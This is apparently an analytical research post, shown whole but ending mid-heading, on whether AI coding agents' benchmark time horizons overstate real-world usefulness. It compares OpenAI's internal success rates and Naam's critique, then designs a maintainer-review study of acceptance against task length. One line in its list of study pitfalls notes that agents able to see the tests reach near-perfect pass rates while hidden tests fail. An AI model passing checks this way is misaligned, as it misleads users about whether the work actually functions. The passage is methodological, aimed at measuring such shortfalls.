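If T is rising from one generation of models to the next, newer models should cope better with repeated change. Their scores on real project histories have improved. In Chen and colleagues' tests, newer models always did better than older ones from the same company. Deng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's score rose from 15% to 30% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and Claude Opus's from 26% to 36%. These scores reflect both success at adding new features and damage to old ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fewer hidden defects.

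Progress on SlopCodeBench has been slower. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 32 of 196 checkpoints (16.3%), while the older GPT-5.5 does so at 29. Astra writes less redundant code, with a verbosity of 0.16, which is below the human average. But it still concentrates complexity in large functions, with an erosion of 0.56 at the highest effort setting and 0.70 at medium, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5.

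## Reading success rates from work inside AI companies

In most of the studies so far, nobody needed the agent's work. Researchers at AI companies, however, give coding agents tasks that they need done, and the company can check afterwards how often the agent succeeded. OpenAI published two accounts of this in 2026.

Success records from work inside AI companies measure S_real, the share of tasks completed to the user's standard, more directly than any benchmark does. But a request to find out why a training run has stalled, for example, doesn't come with a fixed set of tests. The records therefore don't include the pass rate, S_test, and we can only estimate q, the acceptance rate among passing solutions, by using a pass rate from another source.

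### Success with and without help

The first account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September and covers January to July. A classifier agent judged whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose in several of these time bands. However, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

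Real success means work the user would accept as it stands, so these interventions matter. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks with help allowed, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone.

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

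| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these figures don't continue the September series. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

A change in the mix of tasks could change the overall success rate considerably, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, switching ten of every hundred tasks from coding to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by about five percentage points, even with the same agent. In September OpenAI listed monitoring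 among the uses that had grown notably since January.

A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. At those two rates, a 23-point rise would require 43 of every 100 tasks to switch from coding to monitoring. Researchers also delegated more high-level work over time, which may have made the tasks within each band harder.

### Turning four percentages into a horizon

We can roughly estimate the real horizon from the four percentages. This is our calculation, not OpenAI's. We place each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer) and draw a logistic curve through the two points for each month.

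In March the curve has a slope β of 1.0 and reaches 50% at about 0.84 hours. In October the slope is 0.66 and the curve reaches 50% at 2.2 hours. The real horizon would then be doubling every 5.0 months, more slowly than the measured horizon, for which Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The accumulating-defect model predicts this slower growth when T, the human task time per disqualifying defect, doesn't keep up with the measured horizon.

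The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data, though. The percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from 4.1 to 6.3 months. If a change in the mix of tasks had added five percentage points to both October figures, correcting for it would give a doubling time of seven months.

The choice of curve matters even more. All four success rates are below 50%, so finding the horizon means extending the curve towards shorter tasks, and in March that takes it from 2.8 hours to under one. The next table compares three curves:

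| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, a slope for each month | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Logistic, one slope for both months | 37 min | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |
| Ord's flexible curve | 35 min | 2.2 hours | 3.7 months | 3 min | 10 min | 4.3 months |

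The second curve has a slope of 0.83 and is within 1.5 percentage points of each reported success rate. METR found in favour of a single slope for all models, which is some reason to prefer this curve. Ord's curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), passes through all four points with nearly the same shape in both months (κ is 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October). With either curve, the 50% horizon doubles about as fast as the measured horizon.

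The curves differ most on short tasks. Success on 15-minute tasks rose from 77% to 81% according to the first curve, and from 68% to 87% according to the second. Reliable success rates for short tasks would therefore be more useful for estimating these horizons than more data on long tasks.

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, a comparison that doesn't require fitting a curve. If success falls steadily with task length, the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. So the real-world horizon at that success rate did not stagnate, unless the improvement came mainly from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

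### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

A much more pessimistic reading comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compares 80% horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with those suggested by benchmarks and by *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The ratios are large:

| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
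|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Benchmark estimate for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives company horizons of 12 minutes for OpenAI (ratio of 133) and nine minutes for Google (ratio of 177). If Naam used the same company figures throughout, the benchmark estimates for matching models are 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

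Naam takes Google's figures from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Both findings are consistent with a short horizon for unassisted work, but neither requires one. Research could speed up considerably even if people check an agent every few minutes, or hardly at all if computing power is the bottleneck.

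Naam argues that the gap is also widening every month, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon on the first curve in the earlier table also grew slowly, taking 19 months to double. But the other two curves fit the same percentages about as well, and their 80% horizons doubled in about four months. A widening gap at 80% success is therefore possible, but the two published bands from March and October are far from establishing it.

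### How an index becomes a number of hours

For benchmark performance, Naam's comparison relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The usual way to convert such an index to hours is to take the models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, then fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon. The line shows how much longer the horizon tends to be for each extra point, so it can be used to estimate a horizon for a model that METR hasn't measured.

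Suppose a ten-point rise usually goes with a fourfold longer horizon. A model 20 points above the last one METR measured would then have an estimated horizon 16 times as long. If ten points at the top of the scale meant only a threefold increase, the correct multiple would be nine. Small errors in the line therefore grow quickly beyond the measured models.

One criticism Naam lists is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ as a reason for caution. The distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain needn't be the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The post also suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and METR's horizons may come from a shared flaw. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

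We can check the converted figures against METR's own. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. At that ratio, the 6.6 hours for OpenAI's matching model would correspond to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours, close to the work week that Faisal reports for recent models. The 26.7 hours for the best models would correspond to 107 to 160 hours, roughly three to four work weeks. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore better supported than those of 133 and 177.

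Another criticism on Naam's list is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. That could affect the comparison with the best models, since some of those may have been Anthropic's while the success rates came from OpenAI and Google. It matters much less when the comparison uses matching models. Even without matching, Anthropic would need a very long lead to explain a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current measured pace.

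Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and criticizes the company for the omission. Anthropic has instead published a measure of how much work Claude takes on. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Claude's share of the work can rise even if the share of attempts that succeed stays the same.

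### Small shortfalls and large ratios

A ratio of 33 makes agents look many times worse at real work than at benchmarks. But at 80% success, a modest and constant discount is enough to produce it. If users accept a share c of passing solutions at every task length, and β = 1, then

ratio of the 80% horizons = 0.2/(c − 0.8)

The ratio is 2 when c = 0.9, 10 when c = 0.82, and 33 when c = 0.806. It reaches 133 when c = 0.8015, less than half a percentage point below 0.806. There is no real 80% horizon when c is 0.8 or lower. Naam's ratios fall where this formula is most sensitive to c, so an increase from 33 to 133 could reflect almost no change in the quality of agents' work.

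However, a discount of a fifth can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the measured 50% horizon only 1.6 times as long as the real one. Four times 6.6 hours is about 26.5 hours, which is 12 times our estimate of 2.2 hours for OpenAI in October.

Much of the rest of the gap may come from differences in whose working time the estimates measure. METR's horizons use the times of skilled newcomers to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that such newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI describes its bands only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, 2.2 hours could correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, enough to close the whole gap at 50% success.

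This difference in units wouldn't explain a widening gap, because it multiplies every company horizon by about the same factor and so doesn't change the doubling time.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

Naam's list of criticisms also includes impossible tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to analyse a file it has no permission to open. A person couldn't complete these requests as given either. METR's suite contains few such tasks because METR takes most of its task times from people who succeeded.

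Impossible tasks limit the success rate an agent can reach. If a tenth of requests at every length are impossible and β = 1, the 50% horizon falls by 20% and the 80% horizon by half. If a fifth are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. This is mathematically the same as the constant-factor model, with c equal to the share of tasks that are possible, but the reduction comes from impossible requests, not from defects in the code.

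A ceiling can also explain why the October curve was flatter than the March one. A ceiling of 62% fits OpenAI's four percentages exactly if β was 1.15 in both months and the horizon on the remaining tasks grew from 1.8 to 7.1 hours. That growth is a doubling every 3.5 months, which matches the measured trend almost exactly.

The curve has four adjustable numbers and only four percentages to fit, so its exact fit isn't evidence for the ceiling. A 62% ceiling also can't apply to very short tasks if OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, as Naam's figures imply. But the fit shows that a flatter curve, and therefore slow growth at 80% success, can arise without defects that build up.

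### Can company data separate the two models?

To tell the constant-factor model from the accumulating-defect model, we need q at several task lengths. OpenAI's records have no test results, so the nearest substitute for q is OpenAI's success rate divided by the pass rate that a benchmark curve predicts. The table below shows this ratio, using β = 1 and a measured horizon of 26.5 hours in October. The March horizon of 6.9 hours is extrapolated back seven months from October, using a doubling time of 3.6 months. The last column assumes that a newcomer would take five times as long as OpenAI's estimates, which is the low end of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

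| Month and band | Success rate | Implied q, times as reported | Implied q, times multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 2–4 hours | 23% | 32% | 70% |
| March, 4–8 hours | 13% | 24% | 66% |
| October, 2–4 hours | 46% | 51% | 71% |
| October, 4–8 hours | 35% | 42% | 72% |

With the reported times, q falls with task length in both months and is higher in the later month. This fits a fixed discount combined with accumulating defects, with T rising from about nine hours to 16. The measured horizon nearly quadrupled over the same period, so the real horizon would be falling behind the measured one.

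With the times multiplied by five, q stays close to 70% throughout, as the constant-factor model predicts. So the same success rates support opposite conclusions, depending on what we assume about the classifier's time estimates. The near-constant values in the last column also depend on the March horizon. Zhao's fits gave GPT-5.2 a horizon of about 17 hours, and if we use that figure for March, the column starts at 42% and 35% instead.

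Even with better time estimates, success rates would depend on which tasks researchers choose to give an agent. Researchers are likely to avoid delegating long tasks that they expect to go wrong, so the long tasks in the records may be unusually suitable for agents. That would hide some of the fall in q. As models improve, researchers may delegate tasks they would previously have done themselves, so the success rate in a band could stay flat even while the agent gets better at every task in it. The rate could equally rise because researchers have learned which tasks not to delegate.

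The outcomes are also uncertain, especially when defects are hidden. A classifier can recognize a failure if the researcher complains or the program crashes, but it has much less evidence when the code works today and causes trouble a month later. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, far more work than one person could read closely. Researchers also complained to OpenAI's interviewers about "AI slop", so some poor-quality work may have counted as successful.

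Leaving out unclear outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, adds further uncertainty. If the November figures also leave them out, and a fifth of October's four-to-eight-hour tasks had no clear outcome, the true success rate for those tasks would be 28% if all the unclear ones had failed and 48% if all had succeeded. That range is wider than the difference between the two October bands. This uncertainty may also grow with task length, because it is often harder to tell whether a large piece of research has succeeded than whether a small bug is gone.

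Missing context, rather than defects that tests miss, could explain even a reliable fall in success compared with benchmarks. Benchmark tasks have clear descriptions, while a researcher may ask an agent to "clean up the evaluation results" without saying which results matter or that a colleague has already discarded half of them. The agent may then keep the wrong half even if its code is flawless. Longer tasks usually leave more such decisions unstated, so misunderstandings can build up with length, much as hidden defects do. When missing context is the cause, the user still gets less useful work from long tasks, but clearer instructions would help more than fixing defects in the code.

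## Designing a study that separates the two models

OpenAI's success rates fit either model because they come without test results or a clear statement of whose working time the hours measure. A new study could supply both. Agents would attempt tasks of many lengths, and the projects' maintainers would review every solution that passed the tests. This would measure q, the acceptance rate among passing solutions, at each length. The procedure has five steps, and a bad choice at any of them can create a false fall in q or hide a real one.

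### Step 1: decide what counts as success

Maintainer acceptance comes closest to real success, so it should be the main outcome. METR's 2026 review is a good template. METR sent out patches in waves, so that no task appeared twice in one wave, and paid a bonus to maintainers whose peers rated their reviews highly. For each patch, the maintainers also recorded how long the review took, how confident they were, and how long they would need to write a proper fix themselves.

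METR sent each patch to only one maintainer, so a new study should send a sample of patches to two and measure how often they disagree. METR also restored the projects to old versions, so maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks. Using recent tasks would avoid this problem.

The study should also measure repair time, which shows how much work a rejected solution needs. Suppose an agent leaves an average of one disqualifying defect per eight hours of human task time, and each takes half an hour to fix. Users would accept under 1% of its passing solutions to 40-hour tasks. Yet a person could fix the average solution's five defects in two and a half hours, about 6% of the time the task would have taken. The two models predict acceptance, but a manager may care more about repair time. Researchers should time real repairs on a random subset of solutions, because reviewers' guesses are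 rough.

Hidden tests are cheap at any length, but they miss much of what maintainers object to, so they work better as a supplement. A language model that grades each solution is also cheap. The danger is that its accuracy may change with length:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that maintainers would accept | 60% | 40% |
| Good solutions that the grader accepts | 90% | 90% |
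| Bad solutions that the grader accepts | 20% | 40% |
| All solutions that the grader accepts | 62% | 60% |

In this made-up case, the grader misses more defects in long solutions, so a 20-point fall in q is measured as a two-point fall. If maintainers review a sample from every length band, the researchers can estimate the grader's two error rates in each band and correct for them. Checking the grader only on short tasks would not reveal the problem.

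### Step 2: decide how to measure length

The study could measure task length by maintainers' time, newcomers' time or code size. In the small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio were the same for every task, choosing one group's time over the other's would not change how steeply q falls, because every task would move the same distance on a logarithmic scale.

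But the ratio could easily shrink on longer tasks, since a newcomer only has to learn the codebase once. Suppose that takes two hours, after which the newcomer works as fast as a maintainer. A ten-minute job then takes the newcomer 2 hours 10 minutes, and a 16-hour job takes 18 hours. The longer job is 96 times the shorter one in maintainers' time but about eight times in newcomers' time. The same fall in q would therefore look more than twice as steep per unit of log time if tasks were measured in newcomers' time.

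Newcomers' time is the better main measure of task length, because METR's horizons use it and the results must be comparable. Maintainers can also estimate their own time for each task, as they did in METR's review, so the analysis can report both. Code size is a useful cross-check that needs no timing. It should be measured from the human solution, because otherwise a short task would count as long if the model wrote bloated code.

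Human completion times are noisy. According to METR's note on its modelling choices, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times were estimated by experts rather than measured.

This noise has little effect on the trend in horizons, because all the models share the errors. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for the noise widened the confidence intervals by only 14% even for the horizons themselves. A study of q against length is more vulnerable to the noise, because it compares one set of tasks with another.

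Random errors in the times make the fall in q look flatter than it is, which favours the constant-factor model. In a straight-line regression, the share of the true slope that survives is V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true log times and E the variance of the errors. The rule is roughly right for the regression in step 5 too. With the error sizes from METR's note, and tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the surviving shares are:

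| Range of task lengths | Researchers' estimates | Average of three timed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 4 hours | 37% | 76% |
| 15 minutes to 64 hours | 70% | 93% |

A study that relied on estimates over a narrow range would therefore lose nearly two-thirds of the effect it was looking for.

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", partly corrects for noise in the times. The analyst adds extra noise to the times, refits the model, tracks how the result changes as the noise grows, and extrapolates back to zero noise. On Claude Opus 4.6, METR's correction reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though the note warns against relying much on the exact figure. Measuring the times more accurately is preferable to making a correction this large.

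A systematic error that makes every time too long by a factor of 2.3 doesn't change the slope, but having more skilled people do the longer tasks does. If recorded time rises only as the 0.8 power of true time as a result, the fall in q looks 25% steeper than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out this kind of bias in METR's data, but a new study can prevent it by assigning people to tasks at random. It should also record failed attempts, since the people who give up may be those who would have taken longest.

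According to METR's note, the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. To address this, the researchers can use a first estimate to sort tasks into length bands and a separate timing for the analysis.

### Step 3: cover a wide range and hold the rest fixed

A range from 15 minutes to 64 hours, or eight working days, divides into four fourfold bands. On a logarithmic scale, this is twice as wide as a range from 15 minutes to four hours. For the same number of solutions, doubling the width halves the standard error of the slope, so the narrower study would need four times as many reviews to be as precise. METR says its comparison of trends was so uncertain partly because SWE-bench's task times span a narrow range.

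Long tasks are expensive to make. One reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates the work of timing people on METR's existing tasks at several researcher-years, and adds that most tasks over 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. The lack of self-contained tasks is harder to fix with money. If a week-long task depends on things only the project's members know, an agent may build the wrong thing without writing any defective code. Reviewers should therefore record misunderstandings separately from defects, and the people timed on the task should get the same written brief as the agent.

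Every repository should supply tasks in every length band. In METR's review, the average adjusted gap between test passes and acceptances was 18 percentage points on scikit-learn and 43 on pytest. A study that took its short tasks from scikit-learn and its long ones from pytest would find a large effect of length even if there were none. Each band should also have a similar mix of new features and bug fixes, because new features need documentation and bug fixes often don't.

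### Step 4: have human solutions reviewed at every length

Reviewers may reject long changes more often, whoever wrote them, because there is more to object to. The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of human patches, but that baseline comes from fixes of about 17 lines, so we can't use it to infer how they would judge human patches of 2,000 lines.

Suppose maintainers accept 60% of an agent's passing solutions to short tasks and 40% to long ones, and accept 85% of human solutions to short tasks and 57% to long ones. Dividing the agent's rate by the human rate gives 0.60/0.85 = 71% for short tasks and 0.40/0.57 = 70% for long ones. Almost all of the drop in the agent's acceptance rate would then be due to reviewers being stricter about longer work, or to people also making more mistakes on it.

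METR's human patches were also finished work, so comparing them with an agent's first attempt is unfair. A better baseline is the first submissions from the people timed in step 2. Maintainers can review these alongside the agents' work without knowing who wrote what. The same human attempts then provide both the task times and the baseline.

### Step 5: fit the regression

A logistic regression relates acceptance to length:

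logit q = a + b · ln(t / 4 hours)

Here logit q = ln(q/(1 − q)), the log odds that a maintainer accepts a passing solution. Measuring t relative to four hours makes a the log odds on a four-hour task, and b is how the log odds change with length. Each model gets its own a. The regression also needs terms for the repository and the kind of task, and a random effect for each task, because some tasks may be harder to solve acceptably than others of the same length.

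If q is 60% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 16-hour tasks, then a is 0 and b is −0.29, so users would accept half the passing solutions to four-hour tasks.

If the coefficient b is clearly below zero after adjusting for the human baseline, q falls as tasks get longer. The adjustment should use the ratio of the fitted acceptance rates, as in step 4. Subtracting the human slope from the agents' slope compares odds instead, and can give a different answer. In the step 4 example, the odds of acceptance fell 2.3-fold for agents and 4.3-fold for people, even though the ratio of the rates hardly changed.

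To answer the question about model generations, the study can let a vary with the model's release date. If q falls with length, the real horizon can only keep up with the measured one if acceptance at a fixed length rises fast enough. When the measured horizon grows G-fold in a year, the odds of acceptance at that length must grow by a factor of G^(−b) that year. With G = 10 and b = −0.29, the odds have to double, which would raise acceptance on 16-hour tasks from 40% to 57%. If acceptance stays at 40%, T, the human task time per disqualifying defect, isn't improving, and the real horizon can't pass four hours on this curve. A rise to 47% would mean that T is improving, but more slowly than the measured horizon.

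The slope may change between generations too, so b should also vary with release date. If b moves towards zero, q falls less steeply with length for newer models. In that case the simplest summary is the length at which q is one half, 4 hours × exp(−a/b), calculated for each generation and compared with the measured horizon.

The five models in METR's review would be too few for this, however many patches the maintainers read. The clearest comparison would use successive models from the same developer, run on the same tasks with the same agent software.

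The straight line is used only for convenience. A fixed discount combined with accumulating defects, c × exp(−t/T), also gives 60% at one hour and 40% at 16 hours if c is 0.62 and T is 37 hours. The two curves differ by only five percentage points at four hours, but at 64 hours the logistic curve predicts 31% and the other 11%, so the longest tasks are the most useful for telling them apart.

In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) recommended replacing its two-parameter curve with a flexible one that can only fall, because success on hard tasks affects the two-parameter curve's estimate for easy ones. The flexible curve is also a good check here.

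With random task effects, the fitted line describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, so the analyst has to average over easy and hard tasks to get a horizon. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model this variation in difficulty.

### How many solutions the study needs

Suppose the true acceptance rates are 60% in a short band and 40% in a long one. The number of independent passing solutions needed in each band is

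n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

Repeated runs of one task aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for maintainers' decisions, but a correlation of 0.4 between solutions to the same task is a reasonable starting assumption. With three solutions per task, the required number of passing solutions rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8, to about 170. If a quarter of attempts at long tasks pass, that takes about 680 runs.

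| Fall in q between the bands | Passing solutions per band, if independent | With three per task | Runs in the long band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 690 | 2,770 |
| 60% to 40% | 94 | 170 | 680 |
| 60% to 30% | 39 | 71 | 280 |

The human baseline also adds noise. If the study reviews as many human solutions as AI ones, and maintainers accept 68% of the human solutions in both bands, the numbers go up by about 40%.

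The main expense is timing people, not computing. At three runs each, 680 runs require about 227 long tasks. Timing three people on every task, at 16 hours per person, would take almost 11,000 hours, more than four times the total in the study by Kwa and colleagues. But q depends only on tasks that some model passes. Since a task's three runs usually all pass or all fail, the 170 passing solutions would come from around 57 tasks, and timing people on only those would take about 2,700 hours.

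More runs per task help only up to a point, because solutions to the same task are correlated. If the correlation is 0.4, even an unlimited number of solutions to one task carries no more information than 2.5 independent ones. The analysis has to account for this correlation. METR's maintainer review had nearly three passing patches per task, but METR calculated its intervals by resampling individual patches, which treats them as independent. With a correlation of 0.4, an interval for the average q across all the models should be about 30% wider than this method gives.

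Comparing model generations needs even more data. To detect a rise from 40% to 57% on 16-hour tasks, the study needs about 140 independent passing solutions from each generation, and the older models will pass few tasks of that length. Having both generations attempt the same tasks would reduce that number somewhat.

A null result supports the constant-factor model only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes any fall big enough to matter for a forecast. With 94 independent solutions per band, that interval is about 14 percentage points either way, so a study could find no fall and still be compatible with a drop from 60% to 46%.

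### Comparing a whole task with its parts

A more targeted design avoids most of the cost. It uses a long task that divides into four parts of similar length, each with its own tests. In one condition, the agent does the whole task and submits it once. In the other, it does each part separately, starting from the human-written code for the earlier parts. Maintainers review the submissions from both conditions.

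If reviewers accept 80% of the passing parts and defects occur independently in each part, they will accept 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the passing whole tasks, which have four parts each. Under the constant-factor model, they will accept 80% of the whole tasks too. This 39-point difference is much easier to detect than a 20-point one, and about 21 independent passing solutions in each group would be enough. The parts and the whole share the same repository, subject matter and kind of work, and nobody has to time the tasks precisely, because the whole is about four times as long as a part.

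Results between the two predictions are informative as well. The quantity

x = ln(acceptance rate of wholes) / ln(acceptance rate of parts)

is 1 for a constant factor and 4 for independent defects in four parts. If maintainers accept 60% of the wholes, x is 2.3, which suggests that defects cluster in some tasks or that part of the discount doesn't depend on length. An x above 4 points to interactions, meaning the parts are acceptable alone but don't work together.

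Reviewers' errors compound in the same way. If they wrongly reject 15% of good parts, and their errors on each part are independent, they would accept only about 52% of good wholes made of four parts. The study therefore has to compare human solutions as wholes and as parts too. Agents will also pass more of the parts than of the wholes, so a fair comparison avoids selection bias by using only tasks where the agent also passed the whole.

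A third condition could separate two causes of a fall in acceptance. In this condition, the agent does the parts one at a time but builds on its own earlier code, as agents do in SlopCodeBench. If maintainers accept fewer of these later parts than of parts built on human code, the agent's earlier code is causing some of the fall. If there is no difference and maintainers still accept whole tasks less often, the cause is that more work gives more chances for a defect.

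### Adding one round of feedback

METR doesn't claim that its results show a limit on what agents can do, because its agents had only one attempt. In a second design, the maintainer writes a normal review of each rejected solution, the agent revises its work once, and a different maintainer who hasn't seen the first review judges the result.

Suppose that under the constant-factor model users accept 60% of passing solutions at every length, and that one round of feedback rescues three-quarters of the rest. Under the accumulating-defect model, suppose that T is eight hours and the round removes three-quarters of the defects:

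| Task length | Constant factor, before | Constant factor, after | Accumulating defects, before | Accumulating defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 90% | 37% | 78% |
| 40 hours | 60% | 90% | 0.7% | 29% |

If defects accumulate, feedback has the same effect as raising T from eight to 32 hours. It helps a lot on eight-hour tasks, but the gap reopens on longer ones. If the gap instead closes at every length, the rejections were probably about things a reviewer can explain in a few lines, such as a naming convention or a misread request.

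The revised work needs a comparison group, because a second attempt might improve a solution even without reviewers' comments. A random half of the rejected solutions can go back to the agent with only an instruction to check its work. Reviewers should also record how long they spend writing comments. If a solution to a 40-hour task needs a full day of review, the agent has saved less time than the final acceptance rate suggests.

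### What can go wrong, and how it shows

- Few long solutions pass. The result then depends on a handful of tasks, and it changes when the analyst leaves out one repository or one group of similar tasks. METR's suite has shown how much this matters. Without its public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few research problems. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 came down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

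- The long tasks that agents pass are the easy ones. Suppose half the long tasks are easy, with a 45% pass rate and 70% acceptance, and half are hard, with a 5% pass rate and 20% acceptance. The measured q is 65%, though the average over tasks is 45%. A newer model that passes 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones would have a measured q of 53%, and so would look worse without being worse at anything. The sign of this is that q is higher on tasks that most models pass. Comparing two models only on tasks that both have passed removes the false decline.

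- Maintainers review large changes more strictly. The acceptance rate for human solutions then falls with length as well. If the study has no long human solutions, nothing in the data will show it.

- Longer tasks have weaker tests. More of the rejections on long tasks will then be for missing or broken functions, not for code quality, and q will recover when the researchers run a larger set of tests and drop the solutions that fail. A fall of this kind is real for anyone using the original tests, but better tests would cure it.

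- Tests reject good solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change. This makes S_test too low, and it may happen more often on long tasks, which can be done in more ways. Maintainers should therefore also review a sample of failing solutions from each band. METR did this for 31 patches covering 27 short tasks and found a valid rejected solution to only one task.

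- Agents can see the tests. Pass rates will be close to 100% at every length while hidden tests fail more often on larger programs, as in SpecBench. The tests that define a pass have to stay hidden. Remembered solutions cause a similar problem, and they would show up as higher acceptance on tasks that were public before the model's training.

### Reading the results

The last table gives the acceptance rates that would favour each model. Each pair of figures is for one-hour and 16-hour tasks. The rates apply if the measured horizon grows tenfold in the year between the two AI models, and if maintainers accept human work equally often at both lengths except where stated.

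| Older model | Newer model | What the pattern favours | Growth of the real horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | Constant-factor model | Tenfold |
| 60%, 60% | 75%, 75% | Constant factor at each length, with a shrinking gap | More than tenfold |
| 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | Accumulating-defect model, T fixed | Slows towards a limit |
| 60%, 40% | 67%, 47% | Accumulating-defect model, T rising more slowly than the measured horizon | Less than tenfold |
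| 60%, 40% | 75%, 57% | Accumulating-defect model, T keeping pace | About tenfold |
| 60%, 40% | 82%, 67% | Accumulating-defect model, with a shrinking gap | More than tenfold for a time |
| 60%, 40% (human work 85%, 57%) | 60%, 40% (human work 85%, 57%) | Constant-factor model, with stricter review of long changes | Tenfold, after adjusting for the reviewers |

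## Adjusting a forecast for either answer

Nobody has run such a study, so a forecaster has to work out dates under both answers. This example assumes a horizon ratio of seven and a measured horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026, about the work week that Faisal reports for the newest models. The ratio is a round figure near the 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in METR's maintainer review, and it makes the real horizon 5.7 hours. The forecaster wants to know when the real horizon will reach a work month (167 hours) and a work year (2,000 hours).

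### A fixed ratio delays every date equally

If the ratio stays at R and the measured horizon doubles every D months, the real horizon reaches any given length later than the measured one by

delay = log₂(R) × D

A ratio of seven is 2.8 doublings, which means a delay of about 10 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and about 20 months if it is seven months.

D has to be the future doubling time, as the measured horizon grows from one work month to seven, because the real horizon reaches a work month only when the measured horizon reaches seven. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Press reports of METR's November update show no such slowdown yet. If the slowdown began just as the measured horizon reached a work month,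 in July 2027, the real horizon would reach a work month in February 2029 instead of May 2028.

Applying a ratio measured on short tasks to long ones is also risky. Most of the gap between Sonnet 4.5's two horizons lies in a range where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length. A sevenfold ratio between a day's work and a week's would mean a larger difference in ability than the same ratio in that range.

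### A growing ratio delays distant dates more

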